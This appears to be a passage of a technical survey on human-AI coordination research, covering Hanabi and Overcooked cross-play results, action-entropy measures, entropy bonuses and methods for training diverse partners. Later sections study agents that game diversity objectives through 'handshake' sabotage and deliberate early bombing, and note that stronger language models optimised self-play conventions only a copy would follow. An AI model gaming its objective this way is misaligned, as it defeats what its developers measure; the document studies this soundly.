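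The table gives average Hanabi scores, with standard errors where they matter for the comparison. The convention bot follows written conventions that human players use.

| Method | Intra-algorithm cross-play | With human-trained bots | With the convention bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 15.63 ± 2.13 | 13.60 ± 1.54 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.43 ± 0.02 | 11.64 ± 0.09 | 4.41 |
| OBL level 4 | 23.76 ± 0.08 | 19.70 ± 0.16 | 5.19 |
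| OBL level 6 | 24.32 ± 0.00 | 14.92 ± 0.15 | 5.56 |
| Policies written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 ± 0.16 | 19.34 ± 0.68 | 14.87 |
| Hybrid of IPPO and GPT-6 Astra | 24.14 ± 0.05 | 21.75 ± 0.18 | 21.97 |

IPPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, here trained by self-play. The high-entropy version adds a bonus for keeping the choice of moves random during training, which tends to lead separate runs to the same conventions. The bonus raised intra-algorithm cross-play by almost nine points, to within 0.05 of the method's self-play score. That is close to a complete solution by the measure most researchers in this field use. However, the average score with the human-trained bots fell from 13.60 to 11.64.

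The apparent drop may be due to chance. Each average comes from only four agents, and the standard error for plain IPPO is large. A rough 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of seven points to a gain of three. So most of the gain in cross-play did not carry over to play with the bots, but it is unclear whether high entropy made the agents worse partners for them.

The standard errors suggest why. Plain IPPO agents varied by about three points in their scores with the bots, presumably because each run settled on different conventions and some suited the bots better. The high-entropy agents varied by only about 0.2 points because they had all settled on much the same way of playing, which suited the bots poorly.

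The two OBL versions also had similar cross-play scores, even though level 4 earned almost five points more with the human-trained bots. The versions differ in both level and underlying learning algorithm, so it is unclear from this comparison which of these caused the gap.

Claude Fable 5.1 wrote its policies as program code, with up to two hours for each. It could test a draft with a copy of the draft or with other partners it wrote, but it had no access to the policies from other sessions. Policies from separate sessions averaged 19.50 with each other (cross-play) and 19.34 with the human-trained bots. Their cross-play score was about four points lower than that of OBL level 4, but the two did about equally well with the human-trained bots. This tie did not extend to another human-like partner, the convention bot, with which the Claude policies scored almost ten points more than OBL level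 4.

Chirra and colleagues trained the hybrid with the same high-entropy method but added one term to the training objective, which rewarded the network for choosing the same moves as a policy that GPT-6 Astra had written from a description of human conventions. The added term left intra-algorithm cross-play almost unchanged, at 24.14 compared with 24.43, but raised the score with human-trained bots by ten points. A developer who compared the two methods by cross-play alone would have chosen the one that scored lower with those bots.

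The hybrid also shows that high cross-play does no harm in itself. Its agents agree with each other about as well as the high-entropy agents do, and they agree on conventions that people use.

### Stronger models and the self-play target

Chirra and colleagues also tested what happens when a more capable designer pursues the wrong score. They used Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game in which a team loses points for serving the wrong dish. Self-play training can fail badly in this game. On one kitchen layout, agents from earlier work averaged 145 points when paired with copies of themselves and −81 when paired with agents from other training runs.

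The researchers gave language models of varying ability the same tools and time budget, and changed only the goal. When the goal was to maximise self-play, stronger models wrote policies with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and intra-algorithm cross-play. The stronger models were better at finding conventions that only a copy of the policy would follow.

When the goal was to do well with independently written partners, the stronger models achieved higher cross-play scores instead. They had no access to those partners while they worked, and the instructions warned them against private conventions. Whether greater ability helped or hurt cross-play therefore depended on the goal the models were given. Self-play scores will probably become less informative about performance with unfamiliar partners as the systems optimising for them improve.

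### Cross-play as a first filter

Chirra and colleagues call high intra-algorithm cross-play "necessary, but not sufficient" for cooperating with strangers. It is not sufficient because it only measures whether separate runs of the same method produce agents that work well together. Suppose a training method has a built-in rule that a red hint always means "play your first card". Agents from every run follow the rule, so they understand each other, and $J_{\text{intra}}$ can equal $J_{\text{self}}$. A person who doesn't know the rule would still misunderstand the hint.

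Working well with each other is arguably necessary for a method's agents to all work well with people. If every agent fitted the conventions of a typical person, the agents would mostly fit each other too. When they don't, at least some of them must clash with that person, and the developer cannot tell which.

Calling good cross-play "necessary" is a little too strong, because people adapt and may take on a different role from the agent. An agent that always waits for its partner to go through a doorway first may suit a person who likes to lead, but two such agents will never get through. Low cross-play is a good reason to suspect that an agent will fail with people, but it does not prove it.

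In the published Hanabi averages, the correlation between intra-algorithm cross-play and the score with human-trained bots is about −0.07 across the eight methods in the paper's main comparison that had no description of human conventions. Adding three weaker language models raises it to about 0.5. Eleven methods are too few for a firm estimate, but this is what one would expect if cross-play helps to identify poor agents but is little help in predicting which of the good ones people would find easiest to play with. Including RandomBot had a similar effect on the correlations in the 2025 study.

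This makes cross-play more useful for discarding agents than for ranking them. Hu and colleagues tried several other training methods, including one that trained a whole population of agents, and dropped them without recruiting anyone to play because none reached high cross-play scores in Hanabi. Screening agents this way can avoid a lot of human testing. The 241 participants in the 2025 study played fewer than 2,000 games in total, while Lucas and Allen ran 41 million on computers.

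Researchers almost always test a method by pairing agents trained by one program with different random seeds. This may be too easy a test. Ideally, several teams would each write their own program from the method's description, and their agents would play together. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether the usual test hides failures. They built 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative game Yokai, varying details such as the number of network layers, and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

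That supports the less demanding version of the test, at least for one training method in one game. But a single team wrote all the versions, and independent teams' versions might differ in ways this team did not consider. Wolski and colleagues also found that three of the eight seeds for one version produced noticeably weaker agents, so a filter based on only two or three runs could reject a good method by chance.

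The experiment had no human players, and Simmons and colleagues note that researchers rarely test directly how well cross-play rankings predict coordination with people. They have scheduled a study in which 100 participants will play a game alone and with four types of agent. They will compare each participant's scores with their own baseline and check whether the cross-play ranking also holds with human players.

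## Variety in a single agent's actions

An average score doesn't show how an agent plays. Two agents may score equally well even if one relies on a few moves and the other uses nearly every move the rules allow. Siu and colleagues measured this variety with action entropy and action-response entropy.

### How the measures work

A player in two-player Hanabi has 20 possible actions: playing or discarding the card in any of five positions, and hinting any of five colours or five numbers. Let $p(a)$ be the share of an agent's moves, over many games, that are action $a$. Its action entropy is the Shannon entropy of these shares:

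$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a)$$

The score is measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. An agent that always took the same action would score 0, and one that used all 20 actions equally often would score the maximum, $\ln 20 = 2.996$.

Suppose an agent plays its first card on half of its turns, discards its first card on a quarter, hints red on an eighth and hints 1s on an eighth. Its action entropy is

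$$0.5\ln 2 + 0.25\ln 4 + 0.125\ln 8 + 0.125\ln 8 \approx 1.213$$

Since $e^{1.213}$ is about 3.4, this mix is as varied as an even spread over 3.4 actions. By the same conversion, HolmesBot's 2.560 nats correspond to about 13 equally common actions, and OBL level 2's 2.821 nats to about 17.

The measure treats each position in the hand as a separate action, so a partner that discards on every turn, which Siu and colleagues give as an example of zero entropy, has zero entropy only if it always discards from the same position. If it rotated through all five positions, its entropy would be $\ln 5 = 1.609$, higher than that of the agent in the example above.

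Action-response entropy applies the same formula to pairs made of a partner's action and the agent's response. There are 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs, so the maximum entropy is $\ln 400 = 5.99$.

Suppose a partner hints red half the time and blue the other half. One agent always answers red by playing its first card and blue by playing its second. Only two hint-action pairs occur, so its action-response entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Another agent ignores the hints and tosses a coin to choose between the two cards. All four pairs then occur equally often, so its action-response entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.386$. Both agents have an action entropy of 0.693, but the one that ignores its partner has the higher action-response entropy.

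The entropy of the action pairs is the partner's action entropy plus the agent's, minus the mutual information between their actions. A high value may therefore reflect a varied partner, a varied agent or an agent that does not respond to its partner.

### Variety without randomness

An agent can have a varied mix of actions without any randomness in its policy. In a game with four equally common situations, one agent might follow a fixed rule that assigns a different action to each situation, while another picks one of the four actions at random with equal probability. Both have an action entropy of $\ln 4$, but anyone who knows the rule can predict the first agent's action in each situation.

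A standard identity separates the two sources of variety:

$$H(A) = I(A;S) + H(A \mid S)$$

$H(A)$ is the action entropy. $H(A \mid S)$ is the average randomness left in the action once the situation $S$ is known, and $I(A;S)$, the mutual information between action and situation, measures how much the action depends on the situation. All the variety in the strict-rule agent's actions comes from $I(A;S)$, while all of the random agent's comes from $H(A \mid S)$.

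This may explain how people could rate varied agents highly on a questionnaire that covers the bot's predictability. An agent can use many actions overall and still do what its partner expects in each position. Siu and colleagues likewise prefer to interpret their entropy measures as diversity rather than randomness. But action entropy is the sum of the two terms, so their results do not show which kind of variety is associated with higher ratings.

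### The link with ratings, and where it breaks

Without RandomBot, the line fitted to action entropy (r = 0.301) rises by 27.2 rating points per nat. The other seven agents span only 0.26 nats, from HolmesBot to OBL level 2, so the line rises by about seven points across them. Some of that rise may reflect raters liking OBL for other reasons.

A developer who used the line as a guide for training would try to push action entropy above the 2.821 of OBL level 2. RandomBot is already there, at 2.912. The line predicts that people would rate it higher than OBL level 2 by

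$$27.2 \times (2.912 - 2.821) \approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

In fact, people rated RandomBot lowest, and including it turns the slope negative, at −6.8 points per nat (r = −0.086).

The line keeps rising up to the maximum of 2.996, which uniformly random play would reach if every action were always legal. RandomBot falls slightly short because it can choose only among legal moves. Under the rules in *The Convention Gap* (2026), a player cannot normally discard while the team has all eight hint tokens, and a hint must match at least one card in the partner's hand. Because the deck has only five 5s, a player can hint 5s at only about 42% of opening hands.

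No agent in the study had an action entropy between 2.821 and 2.912, so the data do not show where ratings stop rising. There may be no such point, because a skilled agent and a random one could have the same action entropy but receive very different ratings.

RandomBot has the lowest action-response entropy of the eight agents, 4.109, so including it strengthens the correlation with ratings. The measure therefore seems to avoid this problem, but the value is low because RandomBot loses quickly. It plays cards blindly, and three mistakes end the game. Siu and colleagues explain that its partners therefore mostly face early positions, in which few moves other than hints make sense.

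A rough calculation supports their explanation. RandomBot's replies hardly depend on its partner's moves, so the entropy of the pairs should be close to the sum of the two players' action entropies. Subtracting RandomBot's action entropy of 2.912 nats from the pairs' 4.109 leaves about 1.2 nats for its partners, about what a player would have if it used little more than three actions equally often.

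A bad agent whose games lasted longer could easily score higher. For example, an agent that hints and discards at random but never plays a card would lose no bombs, so most games would continue until the deck ran out, and its partner would have time to make many kinds of move. The agent's own action entropy could be as high as $\ln 15 = 2.71$, above Any-Play's 2.653.

### Rewarding variety

Training needs a reward for each move, while action entropy describes a whole collection of games. The formula itself suggests a solution. Action entropy is the average of $-\ln p(a)$ over the agent's own moves, so a developer can give each move a bonus of

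$$b(a) = -\ln p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the action's overall frequency. In the four-action example, playing the first card would earn a bonus of 0.69 and hinting red would earn 2.08. An action that made up only 1% of the agent's moves would earn 4.61. *Exploration by Maximizing Rényi Entropy for Reward-Free RL Framework* (2020) derives the same term, up to a constant, as the gradient of entropy, here for combinations of situation and action. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) describes a version that rewards an agent for reaching rarely visited situations.

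The frequencies change as the agent learns, so the developer has to keep estimating them. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, use a moving average. After each move, they multiply every action's estimated frequency $p(a)$ by $1-\lambda$, for a small $\lambda$, then add $\lambda$ to the frequency of the action just taken. Their reward includes $\ln p(a)$ with the opposite sign to a variety bonus, so it favours habitual actions, but the same moving average would work for a variety bonus.

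*BCR-DRL* (2024), a method for training agents to coordinate with people, calculates its bonus for varied actions from the logarithm of an action's probability in the current situation. An agent that follows a strict rule gives its chosen action a probability of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so it would earn no bonus however much its actions varied across situations.

A bonus based on overall frequency is easy to game. Siu and colleagues mention a convention of discarding the oldest card that no hint has pointed out, which makes discards from some positions more common than from others. Suppose a fifth of an agent's moves are discards, all from the same position. Spreading them evenly over all five positions would raise its action entropy by $0.2 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.32$ nats, more than the gap between HolmesBot and OBL level 2. The fitted line predicts that this change would add almost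 nine rating points. But a person who relied on the convention would find the agent harder to follow, and the team might lose cards it needed.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) gives a similar example for a bonus for rare observations. An agent can either carry out an inspection or keep a display active. Over a long enough period, the agent earns a larger bonus by keeping the display active because the display produces more kinds of label, whether or not the agent learns anything useful from them.

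A developer could try to reward only variety that depends on the situation. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues did something close to this with agents that send messages (*Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). They rewarded high entropy in the sender's overall mix of messages while keeping the randomness in each situation near a chosen target. They wanted agents to start using a communication channel, so that the ordinary reward could then shape what the messages meant. They warn that most policies that maximise training terms like these earn little of the ordinary reward, because much of what an agent could signal is useless for the task.

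In Hanabi, for example, an agent could choose which card to discard based on how many cards are left in the deck. Its discards would vary and depend entirely on the situation, but a human partner would probably see no pattern in them.

### Strong entropy bonuses during training

Many training methods already include an entropy bonus, but it rewards randomness in each situation instead of overall variety. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, the bonus is

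$$-\alpha \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the entropy bonus, which is usually meant to keep the agent trying alternatives before it settles on a way of playing. Too strong a bonus can ruin the result. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a language model trained with strong entropy regularisation went from writing coherent solutions to producing largely meaningless text.

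In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025, revised 2026), Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues found that a strong entropy bonus can also prevent arbitrary conventions. They trained agents with a much larger $\alpha$ than usual, then made the policy greedy, so that it always takes its most probable action and has practically no randomness left.

They illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. The rows and columns stand for the two players' choices, and both receive the payoff shown:

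$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Agents trained by ordinary self-play settle on the first or second action and earn 2 points. When agents from different runs play together, they earn 2 points if they settled on the same action and lose 2 otherwise, for an average of 0. If both had chosen the third action, they would have earned 1 point every time.

A strong entropy bonus keeps both players close to random while they learn. With a partner that chooses evenly, the first and second actions each earn an average of $(2-2+1)/3 = 1/3$ and the third earns 1, so the third becomes the most probable. If one player slightly favours the first action, the other can earn more by favouring it too, but with a large enough $\alpha$ the bonus moves the probabilities of the first two actions back towards equality. Making the policy greedy then means it always chooses the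 third action, which it had only mildly preferred. In the experiments, the required $\alpha$ was between 1.0 and 1.2.

Forkel and colleagues proved that every finite cooperative game of the type they study has such a threshold. Above it, training reaches the same joint policy from any starting point, and this policy treats interchangeable choices alike. In Hanabi, for instance, swapping red and blue throughout the game would only swap red and blue in the agent's moves.

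The proof covers an idealised form of training, in which the policy has a separate parameter for each action after every possible history and follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the paper extended the result to training in discrete steps with noisy gradient estimates, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and now present the extension as a conjecture.

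The theorem also requires that the bonus affect only the current choice. Suppose a payoff of 2 in the game above led to an extra round with ten pointless options. An agent that could plan ahead to collect more entropy would then have reason to match its partner on the first or second action, and a larger $\alpha$ would strengthen this incentive to adopt an arbitrary convention. An agent can also plan ahead for a bonus of $-\ln p(a)$ added to the ordinary reward, so the theorem does not apply to that bonus.

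### Results and counterexamples

In Hanabi, Forkel and colleagues compared an entropy coefficient of 0.01 with higher values of 0.05 for two to four players and 0.08 for five. The table gives average cross-play scores between agents from separate training runs.

| Players | Low coefficient | Higher coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 |

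The higher coefficient lowered the average two-player self-play score only slightly, from 24.51 to 24.48. The two-player cross-play score of 24.45 beat the previous best of 24.30, which came from a much more specialised method.

The size of the two-player gain is less certain than it appears in the table. Another four runs, listed with the same low entropy coefficient and the same value of the other setting the researchers varied, averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. That setting controls how far training relies on a network's predictions of future reward. When the researchers reduced it from 0.9 to 0.8, cross-play at the higher entropy coefficient fell from 24.48 to 16.18. Raising the entropy coefficient alone therefore does not ensure that agents will be compatible.

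In the cooking game Overcooked, cross-play sometimes continued to improve up to a bonus coefficient of 0.50, whereas the highest value known from earlier studies was 0.1. In the card game Yokai, a moderate bonus helps, but separate runs became fully compatible only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn to play effectively. Wolski and colleagues found that agents trained with Other-Play did better with a coefficient of 0.05 than with 0.01 for all three types of neural network tested.

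Forkel and colleagues also built games in which the method cannot find the best policy that treats interchangeable choices alike. One is a version of Hu and colleagues' cat-or-dog game in which either player can also end the game safely for 1 point. A correct guess still earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. If revealing the pet to Bob takes 8 points from the team, Alice should still do it, because a correct guess leaves them with 2. But revealing beats the safe point on average only if Bob guesses right more than 95% of the time. A strong entropy bonus keeps Bob too random for that, so Alice learns to take the safe point. If revealing takes only 3 points, Bob needs to be right just over 70% of the time, and the method finds the best policy.

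In another game, two players earn 3 points if both choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing if they differ. With a strong bonus, the first two actions become equally probable and the third less probable. The greedy policy then picks at random between the first two, which are interchangeable, and earns 1.5 points on average. Both players could have earned 2 by choosing the third, the only action that stands out.

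*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* tests a harder case, in which no option stands out. Two agents must pick the same card out of five, after seven rounds in which they can point at cards. High-entropy training never did better than chance in cross-play, even with entropy coefficients up to 100,000. Agents that could see where their partner was directing its attention, and had learned to respond to it, picked the same card about 82% of the time. So removing arbitrary conventions is not enough for some tasks, because partners must settle on a choice during play.

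These experiments do not show that action entropy is a good training target. Forkel and colleagues report scores but not the agents' overall mix of moves, so it is unclear whether their trained agents play with more variety than others. Their agents' high cross-play scores also carried over poorly to games with bots trained on human play.

### Tasks that call for repetition

Siu and colleagues imagine a production-line partner that repeats the same action every time. Its action entropy would be zero, and a bonus for rare actions would make it worse at its job.

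For such a task, a developer could reverse the sign of the bonus, as Wu and Sims do. They penalise an agent for departing from its usual mix of actions to suit a particular situation. In two simulated navigation tasks, a stronger penalty led to simpler behaviour and smaller losses when the layout changed, but also to lower scores once the agents had time to adapt. Repetition can therefore lower performance too when the situation calls for different responses.

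Siu and colleagues also mention tasks in which the machine should copy a person's actions. Neither a positive nor a negative bonus for action entropy suits these tasks, because the machine's entropy should match the person's. Rewarding either variety or predictability would give the machine an incentive to stop copying.

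## Differences between agents, and the sabotage they invite

Action entropy describes how varied one agent's play is. Developers often also want a population of practice partners that play differently from one another. Siu and colleagues did not train any agents on the measures in their study, but other researchers have trained agents to differ, and those results show what happens when a measure of behaviour becomes a target.

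### Why trainers want unlike partners

An agent that practises only with its own copy meets only the situations that the two of them create. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to build a diverse population of simulated partners and then train one agent, the cooperator, to play well with all of them. With $K$ partners $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$, the cooperator's policy $\pi$ maximises its average score:

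$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(\pi, \pi_k)$$

A best response to a population of partners is a policy that scores as well as possible with them on average. If the partners are all alike, training with them amounts to self-play that uses more compute.

*Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Lupu, Hu and Foerster, 2021) demonstrated this with a game in which one player picks one of ten rows and the other picks one of ten columns. Ten combinations earn a full point. Only the first column earns it with two different rows, so it suits more partners than any other column. Best responses to populations trained to be diverse reliably found this solution. Without the reward for diversity, best responses from different runs did little better than chance when paired, and so did agents trained alone.

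Hanabi shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *TrajeDi AAMAS poster* (Lupu, Cui and colleagues, 2021) reports that individual Other-Play agents averaged 23.65 points in cross-play, and best responses to a pool of such agents averaged 23.66. Adding a reward for diversity within the pool raised the best responses' average to 24.09.

### Comparing the probabilities of actions

One way to measure how much two partners differ is to compare the probabilities they give to each action. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a measure of this kind from a method called ADAP:

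$$C_{\text{ADAP}} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_1 \neq \pi_2}\Big[\exp\big(-D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1(s)\,\|\,\pi_2(s))\big)\Big]$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if both policies give every action the same probability in situation $s$, and it grows as the probabilities move apart. Training minimises $C_{\text{ADAP}}$, which is 1 for identical policies. If one policy goes left 90% of the time and the other goes right 90% of the time, the divergence is $0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76$ and the term falls to about 0.17.

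Lupu and colleagues' measure, TrajeDi, compares whole games. Let $\tau$ be the record of a game with $T$ steps, and let

$$\delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \prod_{t'} \pi_i(a_{t'} \mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

describe how likely policy $i$ was to make the moves around step $t$. If $\hat\delta_t$ is the average of these values over the $n$ policies in the population, the measure is

$$\text{JSD}_\gamma = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_\tau P(\tau \mid \pi_i)\sum_t \frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{\hat\delta_t(\tau)}{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}$$

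The setting $\gamma$ determines how many neighbouring moves count. At $\gamma = 1$ every move in the game counts equally, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the move at step $t$ counts.

Suppose two agents play identically for 100 moves except that one always opens by stepping left and the other by stepping right. They never produce the same game, so at $\gamma = 1$ the measure is at its maximum for two policies, $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. At $\gamma = 0$ it is about 0.007. Lupu and colleagues introduced $\gamma$ because trivial differences could otherwise push the measure to its maximum.

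A lower $\gamma$ helps less when the trivial differences occur throughout the game. In Overcooked, two chefs carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Sarkar and colleagues describe two conventions that divide these jobs in the same way but have the chefs walk different routes. The routes don't interfere with each other, so a chef from one pair could replace its counterpart in the other without hurting the team's performance. The two conventions still count as entirely different under a measure based on action probabilities.

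They also built a game in which this weakness decides the outcome. Two players each choose left or right three times without seeing the other's choices. The team earns a reward $S$ if the first player starts with left and the second player ends with left. Of the 64 possible combinations, 16 earn $S$ and only one earns another reward, $G$. A useful population of two would contain one agent for each reward. But because there are many ways to earn $S$, ADAP could produce two agents that looked different and both earned $S$. In ten runs, neither agent settled on $G$.

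### Using low cross-play as the measure

A better measure might be how well two agents from different pairs of chefs play together. If they play well, the differences between them probably don't matter to the task. If they play badly, each may have learned a way of playing that the other hasn't.

Sarkar and colleagues derive this measure from the aim of covering the partners an agent might meet. Suppose a population already contains some conventions, and a new one, $\pi_n$, would turn up among future partners with probability $p(\pi_n)$. Adding it improves the population's coverage by at least

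$$p(\pi_n)\Big(J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \max_{\pi^*} J(\pi_n,\pi^*)\Big)$$

where $\pi^*$ ranges over the existing conventions. The term in brackets is the new convention's self-play score minus its cross-play score with the most compatible existing one. A computer can calculate both scores. The probability $p(\pi_n)$ depends on who the future partners are, so the training objective leaves it out.

In the left-or-right game, this objective works as intended. A second agent that earns $S$ also earns $S$ with the first agent, so its net reward is zero. If it earns $G$ instead, its net reward is $G$. In the experiments, the second agent consistently settled on $G$.

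*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) still uses this approach, generating some of its practice partners with an objective that gives self-play a weight of 2 and subtracts half of each cross-play score.

### Handshakes

An agent can lower its cross-play score without learning a new way to play. It only needs to detect that its partner is not a copy of itself and then make the team fail. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal that reveals the partner's identity a handshake, and they describe how one could work in Overcooked:

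1. At the start of the game, the blue chef puts a plate in an odd place.
2. If the green chef is a copy from the same training run, it picks up the plate. Any other partner carries on fetching onions.
3. If the plate has moved, the blue chef cooks normally. If it hasn't, the blue chef ruins the game, for example by doing nothing until time runs out.

The ritual costs the pair a moment in self-play. The sabotage costs them nothing, because a copy never fails the test.

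To see why training favours this, suppose agents using an existing convention serve 10 dishes, and the objective for a new convention is its self-play score minus half its cross-play score.

| New convention | Self-play | Cross-play | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same division of labour, different routes | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Different division of labour | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Same division of labour, with a handshake | 9.8 | 0 | 9.8 |

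The handshake wins, although it adds no new way of dividing the work. The missing factor $p(\pi_n)$, the probability of meeting such a partner, would have ruled it out. Hardly anyone leaves a plate on the floor and gives up when nobody collects it, so both that probability and the gain in coverage are close to zero.

### Early bombing in Hanabi

Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, observed and counted this behaviour in trained agents. They trained new agents to be incompatible with each of four existing ones. In three quarters of training games, a new agent played with a copy of itself for the normal reward. In the rest, it played with the existing agent, and the sign of the reward was reversed.

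A Hanabi team that loses all three bombs scores zero, so an agent can make its team fail quickly. Suppose the new agent's copies always open with a colour hint, but its current partner opens by pointing out the 3s in the agent's hand. The agent now has evidence that it is playing with a stranger. It also knows which of its cards are 3s, and none of them can be playable because no cards are on the table yet. It plays one and loses a bomb, and two more such plays end the game.

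Cui and colleagues counted a sabotage whenever an agent played a card that the hints had already shown to be unplayable. The table compares agents trained simply to minimise cross-play with agents trained by the researchers' method, ADVERSITY. Rank Bot prefers number hints, Color Bot prefers colour hints, and Clone Bot is human-trained.

| Existing agent | Cross-play score, simple minimisation | Cross-play score, ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game, simple minimisation | Sabotages per game, ADVERSITY |
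|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Bot | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Color Bot | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Clone Bot | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| OBL level 5 | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

For comparison, OBL agents play about 0.06 such cards per game with copies of themselves, through mistakes and risky bets. Color Bot's figure of 1.14 understates the problem. A colour hint rarely proves that a card is unplayable, so the agent trained against Color Bot played cards blindly instead, which the strict definition doesn't count.

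The agents trained by simple minimisation averaged almost 24 points in self-play and practically zero with the agent they had been trained to differ from. They fully satisfied the measure but defeated its purpose, because a cooperator that practises with such a partner can at best learn the signal that gets it to cooperate.

These agents also sabotaged games with the other three existing agents, which they had not trained with, playing 1.57 known-unplayable cards per game. A person would also be an unfamiliar partner.

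### Reinterpreting the hidden cards

ADVERSITY prevents sabotage by making it impossible for the agent to tell from the game so far which partner it has. It builds on the way Off-Belief Learning reinterprets past moves. For each turn in training, the procedure is as follows:

1. The program picks a partner at random. With probability $\lambda$, it is the existing agent. Otherwise it is a copy of the agent in training.
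2. The program deals a new set of hidden cards that fits everything the agent has seen. If it picked the existing agent, it chooses cards that would explain the game if that agent had made all the earlier moves. If it picked the copy, it interprets the moves as coming from the previous level of training.
3. The agent makes its move in this imagined game and the chosen partner replies.
4. The points count positively if the partner was the copy and negatively if it was the existing agent.

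The same history can therefore come before a reward for success or a reward for failure. A password is no use to the agent, and it can do well only by choosing moves that a copy of itself will understand and the existing agent will misread.

Cui and colleagues trained seven levels of agents in this way, starting at $\lambda = 0.25$ and lowering it to zero by the fifth level, so agents in the last levels were not rewarded for being different. They were still incompatible with the existing agent, which is good evidence that they had learned stable conventions of their own. For example, the agents trained against Rank Bot used colour hints to mark playable cards.

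Agents trained with ADVERSITY and those trained by simple minimisation also differ in how they score with other partners. One ADVERSITY agent trained against Rank Bot averaged 2.18 points with it, but 19.76 with Color Bot and 20.39 with OBL. The corresponding agent from simple minimisation averaged about 1 point or less with all three.

The method needs a lot of computation, which Cui and colleagues consider its main limitation. It also applies only to games in which players take turns, see each other's moves and have private information. In Overcooked, both chefs can see the whole kitchen, so there is nothing to reinterpret.

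### Mixed-play

Sarkar and colleagues designed CoMeDi as a remedy for such games. It adds a third kind of practice game, called mixed-play. The program chooses each player's moves from either the new convention or an existing one until a random moment. From then on, both players follow the new convention and receive the normal reward.

An agent that finds an unmoved plate can no longer conclude that failure will pay, because the game may be about to turn into self-play. The full objective for a new convention $\pi_n$ is to maximise

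$$J(\pi_n,\pi_n) - \alpha J(\pi_n,\pi^*) + \beta J_M(\pi_n,\pi^*)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the most compatible existing convention, $J_M$ is the mixed-play score, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights.

The researchers tested different values of $\beta$ in a game where two players stand on a line of five spaces. On each of two turns, both must move one or two spaces, and they earn a point for landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so no sensible player would do it.

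| $\beta$ | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 24% |

Training without mixed-play produced the lowest cross-play score and the worst agents. With too much mixed-play, the new convention was often a copy of the old one. The best amount was in between, and the researchers could recognise it because they knew what sabotage looks like in this game.

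### People's games with CoMeDi

Sarkar and colleagues then trained four agents for Overcooked and recruited 25 people online to play with them. One agent learned through plain self-play. The other three each learned from a population of eight, built with ADAP, simple cross-play minimisation or CoMeDi. Each person played two 40-second rounds with each agent in each of two kitchens. The table gives the average number of dishes served.

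| Agent | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Simple cross-play minimisation | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |

In both kitchens, CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was statistically significant. In Coordination Ring, where the chefs must avoid bumping into each other, participants also rated it highest on every survey question, including whether they would like to work with the agent again. One wrote that it "adapted to my moves like he can see into the future". Another complained that it sometimes broke the flow. The researchers attribute this to its lack of memory.

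CoMeDi also beat an expert human partner in Coordination Ring, by 3.68 dishes to 3.25. That comparison is weaker because only eight people played with the expert, none of them from the online group, and the p-value was 0.045.

The study shows that people can like an agent trained without human data, but it does not isolate the effect of a diverse population. In Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi agent served 5.36 dishes when paired with a copy of itself, while the other three agents served between 1.90 and 3.47. People may have preferred it partly because it was better at cooking.

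The researchers' analysis of which conventions people followed offers some support for diversity. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 players mostly followed the convention that plain self-play had found, so the other seven conventions describe little of what people did. In Cramped Room, however, no player mostly followed the self-play convention. Sixteen mostly followed the fifth convention, eight the second and one the sixth.

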